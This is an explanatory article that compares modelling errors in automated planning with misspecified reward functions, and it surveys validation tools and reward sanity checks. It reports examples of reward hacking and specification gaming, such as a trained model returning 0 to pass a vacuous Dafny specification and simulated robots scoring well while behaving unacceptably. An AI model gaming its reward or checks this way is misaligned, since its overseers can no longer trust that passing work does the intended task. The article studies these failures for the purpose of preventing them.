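# Finding errors in AI objectives with validation methods from automated planning

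## What is a specification error in a planning model, and what is one in a learned agent's objective?

Automated planning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called a planner, works out a sequence of actions that turns a starting situation into a desired one. The planner uses a domain model, which is a formal description of the facts that can hold in a world and the actions that change them. Engineers have used planners in space missions, search and rescue, and logistics. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, class such systems as safety-critical because a failure could be catastrophic. People write the domain models and sometimes leave things out, so planning researchers have built tools for finding the mistakes since the late 1990s.

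Many newer AI systems learn their behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical score, and shifts towards whatever scores well. A reward function produces the score, and a person (or, increasingly, a language model) has to write that too. If the reward function leaves something out, training can produce an agent that is very good at something its designers didn't intend. Whether the planning tools could catch such omissions before the agent is deployed depends on how similar they are to errors in planning models. The two kinds of error are alike in most respects but differ in one important way.

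### Planning problems

*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) represents a classical planning problem compactly as a triple (D, I, G). The domain model D = (F, A) consists of a set of facts F and a set of actions A. I is the set of facts true at the start, and G is the set of facts that must be true at the end. Each action has preconditions *pre* and two lists of effects, *add* and *del*. The agent can take the action in state s only if *pre* ⊆ s, and the next state is then (s \ *del*) ∪ *add*.

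A state is a list of what is currently true. An action requires certain items to be on the list, and it removes some items and adds others. A plan is a sequence of actions, each possible in the state where it occurs, that ends in a state containing everything in the goal G. Engineers usually write all this in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL).

The standard toy example in automated planning is Blocksworld, in which a robot arm stacks blocks on a table. In the PDDL version in *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025), the action "pick-up" has three preconditions: the block is clear, the block is on the table, and the hand is empty. *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests for language models, explains in plain English that a block is "clear" if no other block is on top of it and the arm has not already picked it up.

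Suppose the engineer forgets the word "clear". Block B sits on block A, A sits on the table, and the goal is to hold A. Under the correct model, the shortest plan has three actions: take B off A, put B down, and pick up A. Under the faulty model, the arm can pick up A immediately, so a one-action plan is valid, and a planner built to find the shortest plan will correctly return it. The arm ends up holding A with B still on top. This is an unintended plan, meaning one that is valid under the written model and goal but that the engineer would reject.

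Shrinah and Eder write that modelling errors can cause a planner to find no plan, to produce plans that fail in the real world, or to produce unsafe ones. Broadly, the model is either too strict or too permissive. The definition of a complete domain model in McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati's *Issues in Planning Domain Model Engineering* (2016) excludes both faults, because it requires every plan the model yields to be acceptable under the requirements and every acceptable plan to be derivable from the model.

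Errors that make a model too strict are much easier to notice. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) describes two ways a known good plan can fail when a plan checker runs it through a faulty model. The plan may reach an action that cannot be taken, which points to a wrong precondition or a missing earlier effect, or it may finish without reaching the goal, which points to wrong or missing effects. Checking good Blocksworld plans would never reveal the forgotten "clear", because deleting a precondition never makes a good plan invalid.

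Language models make similar errors when they write PDDL. In household tasks simulated in text, *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) traced most simulation errors to missing or wrong preconditions and effects, such as leaving out that the robot must be holding an object before it can put it somewhere. The same errors also appeared in planning models that had completed their task, when no step of the task exposed them, so a successful run is weak evidence that a planning model is correct.

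### Rewards, policies and the parcel robot

The usual formalism for learned agents is the Markov decision process (MDP). Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, write it as ⟨S, A, T, R, γ, s₀⟩. S is a set of states and A is a set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. R(s, a) is the reward for taking a in s, γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and s₀ is the starting state. A policy π: S → A picks an action in each state and is now often a neural network. An optimal policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. If the transitions and rewards are known and there are few enough states to list in a table, an algorithm can compute an optimal policy directly, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. Otherwise the agent has to learn a good policy from experience.

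The formalisms used in planning and reinforcement learning are closely related. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) describes a planning problem as shorthand for a state model with a transition function and a set of goal states, and *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (2021) treats PDDL domains as MDPs in which every action has one certain outcome. They differ mainly in how the designer states what is wanted, which is a set of facts that must hold at the end in planning and a number for each step in reinforcement learning.

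A small example can serve for both. A robot has to carry a parcel to a desk. It earns 10 for delivering the parcel and loses 1 for every action it takes. There are two routes:

- The short route goes through a door and across a wet floor. It takes 3 actions, so the return is 10 − 3 = 7.
- The long route stays dry. It takes 5 actions, so the return is 10 − 5 = 5.

(These are plain sums. Discounting would shrink both numbers without changing their order.)

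The author wants the robot to stay off the wet floor but left this out of the objective because they believe the door on the short route is locked. The author's model is whatever the person writing the objective believes about the agent and its world. In this model, only the long route exists, so the reward produces the behaviour the author wants. In the actual building, the door is open, so the optimal policy crosses the wet floor and earns 2 more reward than the behaviour the author wanted.

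This objective is misspecified, meaning that an agent can satisfy it fully while violating what its author wanted. The repair is easy once someone sees the problem. A penalty of more than 2 for stepping on the wet floor makes the long route the best one. A penalty of exactly 2 produces a tie, so a policy that crosses the floor would still count as optimal. The planning version of the task has the same error. Its written goal is "parcel at desk", but the intended goal also contains "floor untouched", a fact that is true at the start and that crossing the floor deletes.

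### Validation and verification

Engineers distinguish between validating such a robot and verifying it. Cesta, Finzi and colleagues (2010), who worked on a planner for the Mars Express spacecraft, use the traditional wording in *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system*. Validation, "building the right system", means checking whether the model captures the knowledge and aims of the people behind it. Verification, "building the system right", means checking whether the system meets its stated requirements. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, applies the same terms to AI systems in general and lists reward hacking (earning high reward through a flaw in the reward function, without doing the intended task) under specification and validation.

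A correct proof that the parcel robot's policy maximises the written reward would verify the policy against that reward, but the robot would still cross the wet floor.

Planning researchers don't always use "validation" and "verification" for different things. Cesta and colleagues use "domain validation" for showing that no plan allowed by a domain model can violate certain given properties. Shrinah and Eder call a very similar check "domain model verification". Both checks start from a property that somebody has already written down. Whoever wrote the parcel task left the wet floor out of the reward because the door was supposedly locked, and for the same reason would probably not think to write a safety property about the floor. A tool that needs the property as an input will help this person only if the property comes from somewhere else, or if the tool can show them the unwanted behaviour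 and let them object.

Planning researchers also grade models by maturity. Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati (2025), in *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning*, take over a scale from 1997 with four levels:

- **Initial:** the model covers only some aspects of the domain and is not yet syntactically correct.
- **Compilable:** software can parse it, but it does not capture the full dynamics of the domain.
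- **Runnable:** a planner can use it to solve at least some of the intended problems.
- **Proven:** it satisfies the requirements of the application and is fit for production.

The scale suits reward functions well. The parcel reward is runnable, since a robot can train on it and will deliver parcels, but it is not proven. The difficulty is in getting from runnable to proven.

A reward function can pass the checks made before training and still fail to teach the task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) presents a benchmark for methods in which a language model proposes reward functions, a policy trains on each, and the results feed into the next proposals. In one run, the language model wrote eight reward functions for teaching a robot arm to press a button, and all eight passed the screening that comes before training. The policy trained on the best one succeeded 89% of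 the time, and the policy trained on the worst never succeeded. Telling them apart took a million training steps per candidate, which is much of the reason an earlier check would be useful.

### The errors side by side

| In a planning model | In a learned agent's objective | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition: "pick-up" without "clear" | Missing constraint: no rule about the wet floor | Behaviour the author would have ruled out counts as valid |
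| Incomplete goal: "tea is made" | Incomplete reward: points for scratching an itch, too little concern for force | Something the author cares about is left to chance |
| Wrong effect: an action does not do what the model records | Wrong belief about the agent: the "locked" door | The author predicts one behaviour and gets another |

Leaving a precondition out of a planning model is the same mistake as leaving a constraint out of an objective, but the missing precondition shows up more readily when the machine acts. If an arm tries to lift a block with another block on top, the action fails, and somebody will probably notice. The parcel robot delivers its parcel early, with no failure to reveal the missing constraint.

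Mechergui and Sreedharan's 2023 paper gives an everyday example of an incomplete goal. A user asks a household robot for a cup of tea, and the robot makes it from the nearest leaves, which are the poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard. The user wanted good tea but either forgot to say so or never considered that the robot might use bad leaves. Mechergui and Sreedharan call a goal misaligned if some plan achieves the goal as written without achieving the user's actual goal. The distinction between an incomplete goal and a missing constraint is partly a matter of notation, because a model's author can often rewrite a rule about the route, such as "floor untouched", as a fact that must hold at the end.

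Incomplete rewards also occur in tasks more realistic than toy problems. The reward-design benchmark includes a task in which an assistive robot scratches a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the task's built-in reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's simulated arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. In a set of humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reward for walking or crawling, and human raters judged all 9 unnatural. The raters were two of the paper's authors, so this is thin evidence of what people in general would think. More persuasively, the researchers scripted two policies by hand, one hopping while facing backwards and the other rocking in place, and these earned about as much reward as the trained ones, so a quirk of training can't be the explanation. Like an unintended plan that exposes an error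 in a domain model, each script is a concrete behaviour that satisfies the specification but that nobody would accept.

The main difference between a wrong effect and a wrong belief is that the effect is written in a file, where an engineer or a program can inspect it, while the belief is in someone's head. In their 2024 paper, Mechergui and Sreedharan imagine an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe end state and one to an unsafe one. A supervisor who has mixed up the switches will write a reward that sends the agent to the unsafe state, and taking more care over the reward won't help while the supervisor is still confused. People can also overestimate or underestimate what a robot can do. The tea drinker wrongly thinks the robot can climb a ladder to fetch the good leaves, and the parcel author wrongly thinks the robot can't get through the door. Underestimates are more dangerous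 because people don't bother to forbid what they think is impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table, which is Mechergui and Sreedharan's example.

All of these accept too much, but an objective can also be too strict. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) examines answer keys that language models write and that are used to train other language models. A program called a grader rewards each output that matches the key. The reward can be wrong in only two ways. Correct outputs missing from the key get no reward, which the paper calls starvation, and incorrect outputs in the key get rewarded, which it calls pollution. It reports a pollution rate of 0.179, meaning that nearly 18% of the rewarded outputs were wrong. Starvation and pollution correspond to the two halves of McCluskey and colleagues' completeness. More training will not expose either error, because the training process has no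 definition of "correct" other than the key.

### Faulty objective or faulty learning?

An agent can behave badly even when its objective is sound, and it is easy to blame the objective by mistake. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a teaching tool built around a five-by-five grid, provides an example. An agent starts in one corner, earns 10 for reaching the opposite corner, and normally loses 10 for falling into a pit. If a student changes the pit's reward to +5, the agent starts diving into pits, even though the optimal policy under the edited reward still walks to the far corner. On the tool's default settings, that walk is worth about 6.4 from the start, and by the same arithmetic the nearest pit is worth about 4.0. The agent dives into pits because it hasn't explored enough to find the better option. If the student raises the pit's reward to +20, the pit is worth about 16.9 and the optimal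 policy heads for it, so the reward is at fault. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, and telling them apart requires comparing it with the optimal policy. That is easy on a grid of 25 cells, but nobody can compute the optimal policy for a large neural network, so the diagnosis becomes much harder.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a sound objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes specification gaming, where the specification is flawed, from goal misgeneralization, where the agent learns an unintended goal that fits its training data and becomes apparent only in new situations. If the parcel author adds the wet-floor penalty but trains the robot only in buildings with dry floors, the robot may well walk through the first puddle it meets. Tools that inspect the objective cannot find this kind of error, because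 the objective is sound.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Planning tools mostly repair the description of the world. Bercher and colleagues reviewed methods of model repair, which change a faulty model until it meets given constraints. They found that most of these methods work either on problems that have no solution or on models that disagree with example plans. The typical repair adds or removes preconditions and effects. A well-known method from 2010 changes the starting state instead. A mostly theoretical proposal from 2014 includes changing the goal, but Bercher and colleagues knew of no implementation of it.

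The priorities make sense for planning, because a planning model can be corrected by comparing it with the real world. If a model of a warehouse has a truck in two places at once, the model is wrong, and there is a real warehouse to check it against. Several newer methods also take as input plans that the repaired model must exclude, which Bercher and colleagues motivate with plans that turned out not to work in the real world.

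The 2024 *Expectation Alignment* paper separates an MDP into its reward, R, and everything else. In the parcel example, everything else can be perfectly accurate: the door is open, the floor is wet, and the short route takes three actions. A repair tool that compared this description with the building would find no discrepancy. The error is in R, which is wrong only by comparison with what its author wanted. When the robot crosses the floor, no action fails, no sensor reading contradicts a prediction, and the score goes up.

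One can treat this as an error in the planning model by giving the action "cross the floor" a new precondition, that the floor be dry. The planner then takes the long route, as intended, but the domain model now represents a prohibition as a physical limit. This hardly matters for a planner, because it can use only the actions that its model allows. A learned agent, however, acts in a simulator or a building, where it can still cross the wet floor. Editing a file that describes the floor has no effect on the agent unless the edit also changes the reward or some mechanism that blocks the action.

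## Which errors can be found by checking the specification alone?

The easiest checks need only the written specification. They don't require training an agent or searching for bad plans, so an engineer can repeat them every time the file changes. Planning engineers use them less than they could. McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati (2017) write in *Engineering Knowledge for Automated Planning* that in practice people debug a domain model by running a planner on it. At a 2016 modelling competition, most teams used no specialised tools beyond a text editor, and some didn't know such tools existed.

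### Syntax, types and reachability

A parser checks that a file follows the grammar of PDDL. A type checker looks for actions and facts that involve the wrong kind of object, such as a robot picking up a room. The rules that Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, set out also require every action to have a unique name and every predicate to have a declaration. (A predicate is a fact with blanks to fill in, such as "at(object, place)".)

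Parsers do not catch every typo. Linköping University's *Troubleshooting*, a help page for a planning course, gives the example of "crate7 - crate", which declares one object of type crate. Without the space after the hyphen, the line declares two objects, "crate7" and "-crate". The parser reports no error, and different planners interpret the line differently.

The same page also describes a tool that lists where each predicate occurs in the starting state, the goal and the actions. It flags predicates that no action changes and predicates that actions can make false but never true again. "Alive" is an example of the second kind in a sample model of a monster-hunting game. "Floor untouched" is another in the parcel robot's planning model, because no action restores it. An author who saw "floor untouched" flagged would have a fair chance of noticing the problem, even without having written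 a safety property.

Symeonidis, Giouroukis and Vrakas, in *A planning problem validator based on reachability analysis*, check whether the goal is reachable at all. Their tool starts with the facts that are true at the beginning, adds every fact that some available action could make true, and repeats until nothing new appears. It also keeps track of facts that cannot hold together. If the goal is still out of reach, the tool reports one of three causes:

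- No action produces part of the goal.
- Some action would produce it, but that action can never run.
- Two parts of the goal can never hold at the same time.

In one example, a faulty "move" action deletes the connection between two rooms, so the robot can use each connection only once. A reward function has a similar fault if it rewards an event that no sequence of actions can cause. Reachability analysis finds models that are too strict, but it would not detect a forgotten "clear" precondition in Blocksworld, because that error makes more states reachable.

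### Stepping through a plan

The best-known plan validator is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, describe in detail. It began as a tool for the 2002 International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans. VAL takes a domain model, a problem and a plan, and simulates the plan:

1. It sets the current state to the starting state.
2. It checks the next action's preconditions against the current state.
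3. If they hold, it removes the facts that the action deletes and adds the facts that the action makes true.
4. After the last action, it checks the goal.

A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when the action is reached and the final state satisfies the goal. For an invalid plan, VAL can also give advice listing the facts that would have to be different for each unmet precondition or goal to hold at that point. This helps when an action has many preconditions. For example, if a factory machine fails to start only because nobody switched it on, the advice identifies that one fact but not an action that would fix it.

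Suppose an engineer gives VAL the correct Blocksworld model and the one-action plan in which the arm picks up block A while B is on top of it. VAL rejects the plan, and its repair advice is to make "A is clear" true. With the faulty model, in which "clear" is missing, VAL accepts the same plan because it checks the plan against the model, and this model allows it.

VAL also has bugs. Abdulaziz and Lammich found that it could confuse a predicate applied to objects OA and OB with the same predicate applied to O and AOB, and they used this to construct invalid plans that VAL accepts. They then built their own validator and used a theorem prover to prove that it applies their formal definition of PDDL correctly. The proof does not rule out mistakes in the specification itself, such as an engineer forgetting "clear".

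The nearest equivalent for a reward function is to write out a sequence of states and actions by hand and add up the rewards, as with the two parcel routes.

### Invariants

VAL checks one plan at a time, while an invariant is a statement that holds in every state the model can reach. A program can often find invariants without visiting those states. *Extracting Lifted Mutual Exclusion Invariants from Temporal Planning Domains* (Bernardini, Fagnani and Smith, 2017) describes how to find one kind of invariant, a set of facts of which at most one is true at any time. "The robot is at X" and "the robot is at Y" should form such a set, because a robot cannot be in two places at once.

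The program proposes candidate sets of facts by inspecting the actions, then tests each set by induction. If at most one fact in the set is true at the start, and no action can make a second one true alongside it, then at most one is true at any time. A "move" action passes if it deletes the robot's old location whenever it adds the new one. Actions that take time are harder to check because two of them can overlap, so the program also has to check combinations of actions.

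Bernardini and colleagues mainly wanted to make planners faster, but they point out that their results can also expose modelling errors. Their example is Rover, a standard planning benchmark in which rovers have stores for samples. A store should be either full or empty, so "full" and "empty" should appear together in an invariant. The program found no such invariant, and the analysis traced the problem to the "drop" action, which the model's author had not modelled properly.

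This is a single example, mentioned in passing, and it depended on an expert who knew what to expect. The program's conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, so it can leave out an invariant that does hold, and a gap in its list may be a false alarm. Still, noticing a gap in a list is probably easier than thinking of every safety property. The model must then be fixed by hand, since Bercher and colleagues knew of no repair method that changes a model to make a desired invariant of this kind hold.

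### Rewards that pay more than once

The parcel reward's designer would also expect an invariant, that each parcel earns the delivery reward at most once. Suppose this invariant fails because the robot can pick up a delivered parcel and drop it on the desk again. Each repetition incurs a penalty of 2 and earns 10, a net gain of 8. The short route is worth 7 if the robot stops after delivering, 15 with one repetition and 87 with ten, and the total has no upper limit.

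Discounting makes the total reward finite but doesn't remove the incentive to repeat the cycle. Picking up the parcel gives a reward of −1, and dropping it gives 10 − 1 = 9. With γ = 0.9, repeating these two steps forever after the first delivery is worth (−1 + 0.9 × 9) / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 37, while stopping there is worth 0.

The error occurs because the author left out a precondition. The rule that gives a reward of 10 should apply only if no reward has already been given for the parcel. The planning version of the task does not have this error, because a plan only needs to end in a goal state and reaching one twice has no benefit.

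A program can find such a cycle without a trained agent. If the states fit in a table, it can treat them as points on a graph, label each transition with its reward, and look for a loop whose rewards add up to more than zero. Such a loop isn't always a mistake. A robot meant to deliver new parcels all day should repeat one, so whoever wrote the specification has to decide which loops are intended.

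Reward cycles often come from extra rewards that a designer adds to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, describes an agent from 1998 that was learning to ride a bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

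In Klassen's simplified version, every move has a reward of −1, and a move towards the goal adds 3. Going forward therefore gives +2 and going back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back.

Ng, Harada and Russell's remedy is potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and restricts the added reward for moving from s to s′ to

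F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Without discounting, the hint for each move is the change in potential. If the bicycle's successive positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forward still earns an extra 3, but a move back now loses an extra 3. Going forward and back therefore gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added any hints. Any loop ends at the potential where it began, so the hints around it sum to zero.

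With discounting, the hints along an endless path add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

If the potentials are bounded, everything except the first potential cancels. Every policy therefore gets the same adjustment from a given starting state, so the ranking of policies cannot change. The shaped and original rewards have the same optimal policies. For tasks without discounting, the theorem also requires the task to end eventually and the final state to have potential 0.

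The theorem holds for bad rewards as well as good ones. If the original parcel reward gives points for repeated deliveries, adding potential-based hints will not change the agent's incentive to keep repeating them.

### Sanity checks on driving rewards

Designers of rewards for self-driving cars mostly did not take this precaution. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight sanity checks and applies them to 19 papers, 10 of them in detail. Failing any of the first four checks in the table indicates a real problem with the reward, while failing one of the others is a warning.

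| Check | Finding or example |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping, for example by penalising lane changes |
| Wrong preference order | 7 of 9 rewards preferred crashing halfway to staying parked |
| Wrong risk tolerance | 0 of 9 rewards demanded safer driving than that of a drunk 16–17-year-old |
| Learnable loopholes | Cars in a racing game stuck to the middle of the track because the reward favoured it |
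| Missing attributes | A reward for progress can ignore passengers' comfort |
| Redundant attributes | A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty can count the same damage twice |
| Trial-and-error design | All 8 teams that described their process had tuned the reward until the agent behaved well |
| Incomplete description | 9 of 10 papers left out part of the problem specification |

Most of these checks need no trained agent, although finding a loophole usually starts with watching one act. The preference check needs only arithmetic. Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and deducts 3 points for a collision. A car that crashes halfway scores 5 − 3 = 2, and a parked car scores 0, so the reward ranks crashing above staying parked.

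Raising the penalty to 15 fixes the order, because the crash now scores −10. The risk-tolerance check measures how often the car may crash before staying parked becomes the better choice. A successful trip scores 10, so one success exactly cancels one crash. A car that crashes once every 15 kilometres (one full trip plus half of another) therefore scores the same as a parked car, so even this penalty allows terrible driving.

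The published rewards had the same weakness. Under the strictest of the nine, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager and still be rated acceptable. Knox and colleagues' figure for the teenager is a rough estimate, and one of the nine rewards came from the racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. A designer could object that a heavy collision penalty would teach an untrained policy never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a competent policy, or raise the penalty gradually to its true value during training.

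These nine rewards date from 2017 to 2020, so the numbers don't describe current systems. The checks have had some later use. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating reward functions, but judged it impractical to check by hand whether a driving reward encourages bad behaviour.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turns preference comparison into a score for how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's. Potential-based shaping does not change the score. In a study with 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, access to the score led to a 41% increase in the rate at which they picked rewards that produced good policies. The sample is small, but the result is some direct evidence that such a check helps people choose rewards.

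Software can also do some of the checking. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) represents the reward as an automaton, a small set of states with rules for moving between them. The program UPPAAL can then check, for example, that the comfort reward falls when acceleration or turning exceeds 80% of its maximum.

### Specifications that almost anything satisfies

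A specification is vacuous if trivial behaviour satisfies it. For example, a robot that never picks up a parcel satisfies the rule "whenever the robot carries a parcel, it stays off the wet floor".

This problem has arisen in training language models to write verified programs. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, which tries to prove that a program meets a formal specification. Unlike a grader that runs a few tests, the verifier covers every permitted input. A grader can turn the verifier's result into a reward, but that result can be correct even when the specification requires far too little of the program.

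Tan (2026) trained a model this way in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581, including partial credit for programs that compiled but did not verify. Tan examined the model's answers to five of these tasks. For one task, about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the result be at least 0. The model wrote a program that returned 0, and Dafny correctly verified it.

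In another task, about the area of a farm, the specification included a helper function that already computed the answer, and the model just called it. The answer is right, so the specification isn't vacuous, but the reward no longer measures whether the model can work out the solution.

Five tasks show that the model exploited weak specifications, but they are too few to estimate how much of the 0.581 came from doing so. Tan then used a language model to rate a wider set of tasks for faithfulness, leaked solutions and difficulty, and kept 1,149 of 2,334. In training on these tasks, reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. This lower reward doesn't measure the effect of exploitation either, because the filter also removed the easiest tasks and the answer format was different.

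*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a verifier cannot detect that a specification is too weak. Verification shows that the specification allows everything the program does, but not what else the specification allows. In the extreme case, the specification is "ensures true", and every program passes.

Their remedy is to test the specification with wrong answers. They run a working program on an input, alter its output, and check whether the specification rejects the altered output. One of their programs returns the largest number in a list. A weak specification requires only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list, so it accepts 100 as the maximum of 3, 1, 4, 1 and 5. Of four wrong answers, this specification rejects one. A stronger version, which also requires the result to be in the list (if the list isn't empty), rejects three.

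Huang and colleagues use the fraction rejected as a reward for models that write specifications. On one benchmark, this improved a model's score for ruling out wrong behaviour by 26% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. The method needs a working program, and it measures how closely the specification matches that program. If the program does the wrong thing, a specification with a perfect score will require the same wrong thing.

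A cruder test doesn't require a reference program. Before training, an engineer can try a few trivial behaviours, such as returning 0, returning an empty list or doing nothing, and see whether any earns a high reward. This test would have found the error in the cowbell task but not the one in the farm example.

### The wet floor again

Suppose the author corrects the parcel reward so that the robot receives it only once per parcel. Delivery is reachable, no loop gives a net gain in reward, and a robot that does nothing gets no reward. The preference check also passes if the author compares delivery by the dry route, which scores 5, with staying put, which scores 0. It fails only if the author compares the dry route with the wet one, which scores 7. An author who thinks the door is locked is unlikely to make that comparison.

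The report on "floor untouched" could still reveal the problem, but only if the author included the floor in the planning model. The model can also contain a false belief. A model in which the door is locked can parse correctly and have every expected invariant even if the real door is unlocked. If a neural network computes the reward, there are no written conditions to inspect, but an engineer can still add up the network's scores for an imagined trip.

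A planner could find the wet trip without the author's help, by searching a model in which the door is open.

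## Can a planner search for behaviour that meets the objective but breaks the intention?

An engineer can have a planner search for a plan that reaches the goal but does something forbidden on the way. Any such plan is a counterexample, a concrete behaviour showing that a required property does not hold. For the parcel robot, the property is that the floor stays untouched, and the counterexample is the trip through the unlocked door.

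Much of the work on this uses model checkers, which engineers first built to find faults in circuits and software. Given a description of a system and a property to check, a model checker explores the states the system can reach and returns a path to a violation if there is one. If it finishes its search, it can also show that there are no errors, whereas testing, as Cesta and colleagues point out, can only show that errors are present. Finishing is difficult because the number of states generally grows exponentially with the size of the model. Twenty facts that can each be true or false give about a million states, and forty give about a trillion.

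### Searching for bad spacecraft plans

Remote Agent, a NASA system that planned and carried out its own activities, controlled the Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999. To validate its domain model, engineers picked hundreds of plans and inspected them by hand, which is slow and error-prone.

The best-known argument for exhaustive search comes from a different part of Remote Agent. In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe using a model checker called Spin in 1997 to examine the executive, the program that carried out the plans. They condensed part of its code, about 3,000 lines, into a 500-line model. The modelling took about 12 person-weeks, while Spin's runs took 20 seconds or less and exposed five errors. In one, a background process checked whether anything had changed and went to sleep if nothing had, so it missed any change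 that arrived between the check and the sleep.

Two years later, Remote Agent froze in flight less than a day after taking control. The cause was the same kind of error in another part of the code, and more than 300 hours of system-level testing had failed to trigger it. The failure shows how easily testing can miss an error that depends on unlikely timing. Because the bug was in a program, it doesn't show that model checking works on planning models.

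In *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners*, Smith, Holzmann and colleagues (2005) used the model checker Spin to search for undesirable plans. They translated a planner's input model into Spin's language and formally described which plans were desirable. In a follow-up, *Automated Testing of Planning Models*, Havelund, Groce and colleagues automated the translation for Aspen, a planner used on the satellite Earth Observing-1. Engineers had been testing such models by inspecting about 100 plans, whereas Spin could examine billions.

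Their worked example is a rover that drills into the ground, stores the data in a buffer and transmits them to a spacecraft. They gave Spin the claim that no plan ever completes a transmission, so that any counterexample would be a plan that does. Spin returned one in which the rover transmitted before it had drilled. The "uplink" activity lacked the precondition that the buffer be full, which is the same kind of mistake as leaving "clear" out of Blocksworld.

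Once they had added the precondition, Spin found no plan. The battery started with 75 units and could gain 25, exactly enough for drilling (70) and transmitting (30), but the model also required a reserve of 10. They raised the starting charge to 85 and the capacity to 110, and Spin found a sensible plan. Finally, they searched for a plan that transmitted without drilling first, and Spin found none. Spin had exposed both the missing precondition, which made the model too permissive, and the battery settings, which made it too strict.

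The Earth Observing-1 model was much larger, with well over 100 activities and about 7,300 lines. Its designers worried that a plan might schedule two activities to use the satellite's data recorder at once. Spin explored 2.5 billion states in 8 hours on eight processors and found no such plan. To save memory, it used a technique that can skip some states, so the result is good evidence but not a proof.

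### Using the planner itself

*PDVer, a Tool to Verify PDDL Planning Domains* (Raimondi, Pecheur and Brat, 2009) uses an ordinary planner instead of a model checker to find errors in planning models. Space missions have flight rules, for example that a rover must stow its instruments before moving. Raimondi and colleagues observed that engineers at NASA's Ames centre checked planning models against these rules by hand. PDVer converts a rule into additional PDDL goals, and the planner tries to satisfy them along with the original ones. If the added goals describe forbidden behaviour and the planner finds a plan, the model contains an error.

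This avoids translating the model into another language, which can introduce errors. PDVer also guards against vacuous results, as when a rule about stowing instruments holds only because the rover never moves. For each condition in a rule, PDVer generates a test in which changing that condition alone would break the rule.

A search that finds no plan is harder to interpret. There may be no such plan, or the planner may have missed it, since many planners skip parts of the search to save time. The test may also be impossible to satisfy. In one trial, the planner MIPS-XXL found no plan for a test that covered every location on the map, because the rover couldn't reach all of them. It found a plan when the test named a location that the rover does visit. A failed search is therefore reassuring only if the planner is complete (it always finds a plan if one exists) and a faulty model could fail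 the test.

### Counterexamples that no planner would produce

Conversely, a search can return too much. Shrinah and Eder argue that earlier model-checking work left the planner's goal out of the search, so the model checker could return sequences that no planner would use.

They illustrate this with a microwave oven. The goal is to heat food, and the property to check is that the oven never enters an error state. Starting the oven with the door open causes an error, so an unconstrained model checker returns the one-step sequence "start oven". This sequence doesn't heat the food and isn't the beginning of any plan that does. A planner would close the door, then start the oven. An engineer who adds restrictions to eliminate the false counterexample may also rule out good plans.

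Shrinah and Eder say that Smith and colleagues' work has the same problem. The planner had to schedule five activities that produce data, with a buffer that held four blocks and two activities that could free up space. Spin returned a schedule that ran both space-freeing activities first, when the buffer was empty, and then filled the buffer with four blocks, leaving no room for a fifth. The schedule violates the property that five data-producing activities take place, but the planner would have rejected it anyway because its goal was to schedule those same five activities.

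Shrinah and Eder define a valid counterexample as a sequence of actions that meets three conditions:

- It breaks the safety property *p*.
- It achieves the goal *g* from the given starting state.
- No shorter sequence contained in it also achieves the goal.

The last condition excludes plans with unnecessary actions, which they call redundant. Without it, almost any property would have a counterexample, because one could insert a harmful action into a good plan.

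To make a model checker look for valid counterexamples, they give it this formula to check:

¬(F(¬p) ∧ F(g)).

F means "at some point", so the formula means that no path both breaks *p* at some point and reaches *g* at some point. A model checker looks for a path on which the formula is false, so any path it finds both breaks *p* and reaches *g*.

The path might still reach the goal first and break *p* afterwards, whereas a planner would have stopped at the goal. Shrinah and Eder therefore add a precondition to every action, that *g* is not yet true, so no action is possible once the goal holds. If an exhaustive search of this altered model finds no counterexample, then F(g) ⇒ G(p), where G means "always". That is, every path that reaches the goal satisfies *p* throughout.

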